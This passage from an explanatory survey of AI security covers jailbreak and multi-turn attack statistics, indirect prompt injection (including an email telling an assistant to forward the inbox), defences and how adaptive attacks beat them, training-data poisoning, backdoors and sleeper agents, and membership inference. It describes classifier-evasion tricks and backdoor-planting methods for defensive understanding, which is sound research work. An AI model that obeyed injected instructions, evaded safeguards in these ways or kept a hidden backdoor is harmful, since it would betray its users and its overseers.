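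Attackers can also combine known techniques. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, gathered more than 60 publicly documented ones and tested 1,500 combinations on each of four models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one for those models by this method would cost more than $14,200, though a more inventive attacker might do it for less.

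Many-turn attacks take place over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a Cisco study of 15 proprietary models in which the attackers adopted personas, reframed requests that the model had refused, split them into innocent-looking parts and escalated gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the success rates, though the attacker is the user, despite the headline's reference to prompt injection. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of many-turn attacks succeeded. The corresponding rates were 3.6% and 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 18.1% and 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova Micro was more vulnerable to single prompts (64.9%) than to many-turn attacks (30.9%), so a single-prompt score is a poor guide to how well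 a model resists attacks in conversation. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its many-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%.

Newer models resist these attacks better, though none is immune. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate was lowest for GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. About three quarters of the participants never broke a model.

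### An injected email, step by step

Wallace and colleagues illustrate indirect injection with an email assistant. The developer's system prompt lists three functions the model can use, to read, send and forward email. The user asks the assistant to read the latest message. The model outputs a line of text with the name of the reading function and the number of the email. The agent program runs this line as a command and adds the email's text to the token sequence.

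An email proposes a meeting at ten o'clock and includes an instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to forward every message in the inbox to the sender. The model receives the user's request and the sender's instruction as text in the same sequence. If it follows the sender's instruction, it outputs a forwarding command for each email. The program that runs the model executes those commands with the user's access rights because it cannot determine whose request led to them.

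Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an injection could extract data without any action by the user. The attacker needed only the user's email address, and the user may never find out about the attack.

Gray Swan designed a contest with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers in which participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model.

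### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, and text from tools such as a web browser comes last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed them at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To generate realistic injections, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant instructions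 in search results, rewarding it when it misled the first model.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. The method also treated every instruction on a web page as hostile, which is safe for answering questions but causes problems for an agent that a user has asked to follow an online installation guide.

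The ranking works only if the program around the model labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge role markers inside a tool's output so that the output appears to come from a more privileged source. The training then helps the attacker, because the model has learned to give privileged text more weight.

Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't reliably help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of small variations on one attack.

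### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen a conversation for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote harmful and harmless conversations to match the list. The researchers translated and paraphrased these conversations, added known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the result. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

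Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as one method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 405 people it invited spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One participant's apparent success depended on a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

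That prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through a long, innocent text for the model to reassemble. They could also have the model answer in a code that a classifier seeing only the answer could not interpret. Both methods make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind.

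Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer roughly one time in five. A version that uses less compute gives stronger evidence of a lower rate, with 5 in 569,000, although the questions and rewards had changed by then.

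Reading every exchange with a capable classifier takes a lot of computation, so the final system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which scores each exchange by multiplying the guarded model's internal activations by learned weights and adding up the results. The model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system needs about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier and flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no one got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

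Anthropic's staff ran these tests on their own product, but they disclose that experts outside the reward programme, working hard and using automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested each of 12 defences with an attack suited to it. For prompt injection they mostly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office tasks and some of the material it reads contains injections. They warn against using the results to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

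| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
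| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 95% |

The original tests of these defences mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated searches that were weak or not designed for the defence being tested. The MetaSecAlign paper reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching did about as well against the benchmark's own attacks.

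MELON, the last defence in the table, is weaker against an attacker who knows its design. It runs the agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the tool outputs. An attack not designed for MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Once the attacker knew about the second run, the search soon found injections that took effect only in the first, and the success rate rose to 95%.

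Many successful injections were hard to detect because they looked like ordinary office instructions, such as a note that company policy requires deleting a temporary file. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. The content Anthropic's classifiers look for is easier to detect in this respect, since instructions for making a nerve agent are recognisable whoever asks for them. Nasr and colleagues did not test those classifiers.

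People still found attacks that the programs missed. On a subset of the tests, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Injection success rates in 2026

A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

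1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, a strong attack on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The real figures rise more slowly, presumably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others.

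Later models resist attacks much better. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. By December, Gray Swan's tracker included newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the tracker's best and worst results.

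| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The tracker's change log refers to a version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the July and December figures may not be comparable. Current models still vary widely. A company that picks a model for its price or its open weights could get one that almost any persistent attacker can hijack.

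OpenAI tests separately for direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, and indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. For GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI reported on in October, Cross gives figures equivalent to 0.01% and 2.87%. Direct attacks now almost never succeed in these tests, but the failure rate for indirect attacks has fallen proportionally much less.

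An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer through the screen without safeguards, VentureBeat reports, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

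Opus 5 produced the most encouraging result. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 3.70% of attacks on it in a web browser succeeded without extra safeguards. After Anthropic switched on detectors for injected text and a classifier that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder covered this test in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Real attackers may well use different methods from the testers, and even if they don't, zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

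### Limiting what an injection can do

The NCSC's David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way SQL injection can be, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. The 2026 results are consistent with this view. They show that training and screening can make successful prompt injections rare, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection however many times an attacker tries.

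He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into using its powers for them. He advises developers to assume that this will happen and to limit the damage with ordinary software. He takes one simple rule from an online discussion, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not forward the inbox, because the stranger has no permission to do so. If the remaining risk is too great, he suggests not using a language model for the job.

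*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that applies this thinking while keeping some of the agent's abilities. CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them, such as a date or an address, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks those origins against the operator's rules before every action.

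Suppose the invoice company asks such an agent to pay a bill. The first model writes a program that opens the invoice, has the second model extract the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A hidden line in the invoice can't add a step that forwards the company's email, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The line could still cause the second model to extract the wrong account number. The fraud then succeeds unless someone has written a rule that an account number taken from an invoice must match the company's records for that supplier. The software can enforce this rule because it records that the number came from the invoice.

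Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as modest, and the security as much better than that of tool filtering, spotlighting or prompt sandwiching. Some of the loss is inherent in the design. If a user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

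The guarantees also depend on the software and rules around the two models. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that inherited Python features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language instead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines multi-agent systems, in which an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to the next. CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

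## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Some attackers poison a model's training data to make the model perform worse. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes early attackers who trained spam filters to block legitimate mail by feeding them misleading examples. Owners test a model before they use it, so they can easily notice a large drop in accuracy. Other attackers change how the model handles chosen inputs, such as one particular photograph, without changing its other behaviour. A backdoor gives the attacker more freedom because he chooses a trigger that he can later add to any input, including ones that didn't exist during training.

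### How a backdoor gets into a model

The simplest example in "BadNets" is a network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker copies some of the training images, brightens one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gives the copies a label of his choice. He might label every altered 1 as a 5. Training then minimises a single total loss:

minimise over w: Σ L( f(x; w), y ) + Σ L( f(x′; w), y′ )

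The first sum covers the ordinary images, and the second covers the altered copies, where x′ is an image with the trigger and y′ is the attacker's label. The two sums hardly conflict, because a network can classify a 1 correctly when the corner is dark and classify it as a 5 when the corner is bright. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore stays about the same.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it. The smallest poisoned share they report as successful is 10% of the training set. Their attacker is a company that the victim has paid to train the network, so it can change anything about the training, but 10% would be a lot for an outsider to contribute.

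They also backdoored a detector of American road signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% for the clean network and 87.1% to 90.2% for the backdoored ones. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Eykholt and colleagues had to search for a sticker pattern that worked, because they were exploiting the mistakes of a normally trained classifier. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose an inconspicuous trigger and train the network to respond to it.

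Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of an ordinary digit image is always dark, so ordinary test images would never have set off their backdoor. Text triggers can also be very rare. If a trigger consists of three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random three-token string has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of matching it. Malware scanners don't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model contains no malicious code, only a learned rule about what to do when the trigger appears.

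### Reaching data collected from the web

An outsider has to get their examples into data the developer will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this.

The first is to buy expired domains. LAION-400M lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve new pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

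The captions stay fixed, so the attacker needs domains whose captions suit the attack. To test whether this was enough, the researchers trained an image-and-text model on a private copy of the dataset with 1,000 pictures replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The model gave one chosen image the intended wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, a similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image as explicit more than 90% of the time.

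The other method exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, the periodic copies that developers usually train on instead of the live site. Editors typically undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The software copied articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied, to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits, and they concede that editing limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

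Both attacks have partial remedies. Maintainers can publish a hash of every picture, so that the download software discards any that have changed. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for legitimate reasons. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and then apply the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime, which the researchers estimate would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. Neither remedy works for general web crawls, which have no trusted original and no editors. The researchers checked two of the datasets and found no signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain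 attack on them.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. An earlier study of language models assumed 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of the size of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

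Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger word "SUDO" in angle brackets and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas they could test a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers only after a model had learned to refuse.

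The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on 20 tokens of text per parameter (weight), which is roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random points in the data. They ran each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

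The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing this total by the number of tokens in each training set gives the attacker's share of the data.

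| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poison. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Another probable reason is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned about it.

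The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

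These results suggest that poisoning is much easier than it would be if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, but they don't demonstrate an attack on a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might take more poisoned examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether a developer's filters would have removed pages that were mostly gibberish.

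The biggest uncertainty is whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this under realistic conditions, and they report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the simpler fine-tuning they tried. They contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study of "sleeper agents", models deliberately given a backdoor during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Those models often kept the backdoor through safety training, especially when they were large.

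### Evidence from 2026

Later training can strengthen a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make them output an attacker's payload in tasks such as writing shell commands. With one kind of poison, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 1.1% after pretraining, 16.2% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 12.5% after the last. In the smallest model, the rate fell from 3.1% to 1.3%. Models trained on clean data never produced the payload. The rise in the larger model could be because a model that has only been pretrained may not follow instructions well enough to carry out the attacker's task, but the figures varied widely.

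Pretraining can also plant a backdoor in a model larger than 13 billion parameters. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data that make the model switch language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 99% for these triggers, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies them in versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This work does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in the 24-billion-parameter model.

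### Filtering and retraining

Many triggers are odd words, so a developer can search the training data for strings to which a language model assigns very low probability. Ordinary web pages also contain many odd strings, so this search produces false alarms, and it misses triggers made of common words. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that teaches a model a response to a prompt that never appears in the training data, so no search of the data could find that prompt.

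Retraining on clean data is another option, with mixed results. Gu and colleagues considered a user who downloads the backdoored American sign network and retrains its last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor was 70.2% accurate on the same signs with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived. The attacker could reduce accuracy on these signs to 45.1% by strengthening the neurons that responded to the trigger before releasing the network, but this also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

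Before retraining, fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, which may include those that respond to the trigger (*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, 2024). Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switched a language model's output from English to German. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

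### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a backdoor in an image classifier without knowing the trigger. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class:

minimise over m and p: average of L( f( (1 − m)·x + m·p; w ), t ) + λ · ‖m‖₁

p is the patch's pattern, and m is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the patch replaces. The last term penalises large masks, and λ controls how strongly. Making a network without a backdoor classify every picture as "truck" takes a large patch, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor that leads to "truck", because the patch can work like the trigger.

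The method then checks whether any class needs an unusually small patch. For each class, it calculates an index by subtracting the patch size from the median and dividing the result by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a single outlier barely affects. It flags a class as backdoored if the index is above 2. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 15, and the patch for "truck" covers 9 pixels. The index for "truck" is (100 − 9) / (1.4826 × 15), or about 4.1, so the method flags it. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains that the owner can then add the reconstructed trigger to correctly labelled images and retrain the network to ignore it.

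An attacker can evade Neural Cleanse by keeping its index below 2. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports highest index values of 1.65 and 0.81 for two attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, so Neural Cleanse classified both networks as clean. It flagged one of the attacks on a dataset with more classes but couldn't reconstruct the real triggers. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) also reports that Neural Cleanse missed its backdoors, whatever their target class.

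### Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse can test every class because an image classifier has a limited number of them, but a language model can produce too many outputs for a scanner to try them all. In the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by looking for triggers in text the model has memorised. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and looks for strings that stand out in it. It then inserts these candidate triggers into prompts and ranks them by their scores on three signs of a backdoor, including unusual patterns in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one.

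*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level.

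The scanner needs the model's files, according to The Hacker News (2026), so API customers can't use it. It also works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. Other triggers are even harder to reconstruct. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, or when several short strings appear in different parts of a conversation.

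A scanner may not need to recover the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. But this seems to depend on the attack, since strings that resembled the trigger mostly failed to set off the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

Some researchers look for the backdoor inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 (1 is perfect). This result may not carry over to other backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a Gaperon trigger that switches English to French. Language probes still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, because the signal was in a form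 they didn't measure. A defender monitoring those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to identify a backdoor's trigger from the weights alone, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, tested in two small language models, the method's top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method found none of the 16 backdoors made by an adaptive attacker, who knew which layers it examines and kept the backdoor training out of them. In the eight models where the attacker filled the untouched layers with random noise to disguise them, the backdoor still worked every time.

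### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

A better detector might catch these backdoors too. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, particular kinds of observer cannot detect some backdoors in particular kinds of model. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer, such as a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any loan application very slightly so that the bank's classifier approves it.

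| Construction | Models covered | What the observer can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Send inputs and read outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | See all the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | See all the weights and training data | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in noise is hard |

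A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. In every case the observer has realistic computing power, meaning it can run only algorithms whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

In the signature construction, the classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. In a loan application, the signature could be in the last digits of the numbers. A checking routine runs alongside the original classifier and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one. The proof doesn't cover inspection of the weights, which might reveal the checking routine.

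The random-feature constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who can see the weights. In these networks, training adjusts only the output layer, and the hidden layer's weights are random numbers that never change. A dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness, then trains the output layer honestly on the customer's data. In the cosine version, adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the decision. Because the key is the same for every input, anyone who sees an altered input next to its original can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor too.

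The proofs do not establish white-box undetectability for language models or for deep networks in which training adjusts every layer. They also don't cover an outsider who can only poison data, an attack that Goldwasser and colleagues think would probably leave traces a statistical test could find. The theorem is therefore consistent with Microsoft's detection rates. But it does mean that the bank cannot rule out a backdoor by querying the classifier, however many queries it makes.

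Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent leaves it and its backdoor unchanged. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network for a new task would notice that the training had no effect.

The researchers suggest ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The customer could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data. The customer could also use a form of randomised smoothing, which works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. But a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

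## Recovering training data from a trained model

An attacker can use a trained model to learn about the data it was trained on. This is possible because training lowers the loss on the training examples specifically, so a model usually fits them better than similar examples it has never processed. If the developer of the invoice reader fine-tuned it on other firms' invoices, the model will probably assign a slightly higher probability to the text of those invoices than to the text of new ones. Some of this difference may be unavoidable. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that a model may have to memorise some examples to reach the best accuracy on new data.

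### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease.

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a network they trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are easy to classify whether or not the network has trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership.

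A better attack requires knowing how a model behaves on data it was trained on and on data it wasn't. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gets this information from shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker knows which data each shadow model was trained on, and so can label its outputs "in" or "out", train a classifier to tell the two apart, and apply it to the target's outputs. This works because similar models trained on similar data behave in similar ways.

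Shokri's attack still doesn't allow for the difficulty of each individual record. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, does. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without. For each one he takes the probability p that it gives the record's correct label and converts it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal distribution. He fits one normal curve to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores, and compares the target's score with both:

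Λ = (density of the target's score on the "in" curve) / (density of the target's score on the "out" curve)

Suppose the scores for an unusual record average 6 when it was in the training set and 2 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model gives the record a score of 5.5, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 400, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record that averages 6.2 when it was in the training set and 6 when it wasn't, with the same standard deviation, a score of 5.5 gives a Λ of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

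### Measuring success at low false-positive rates

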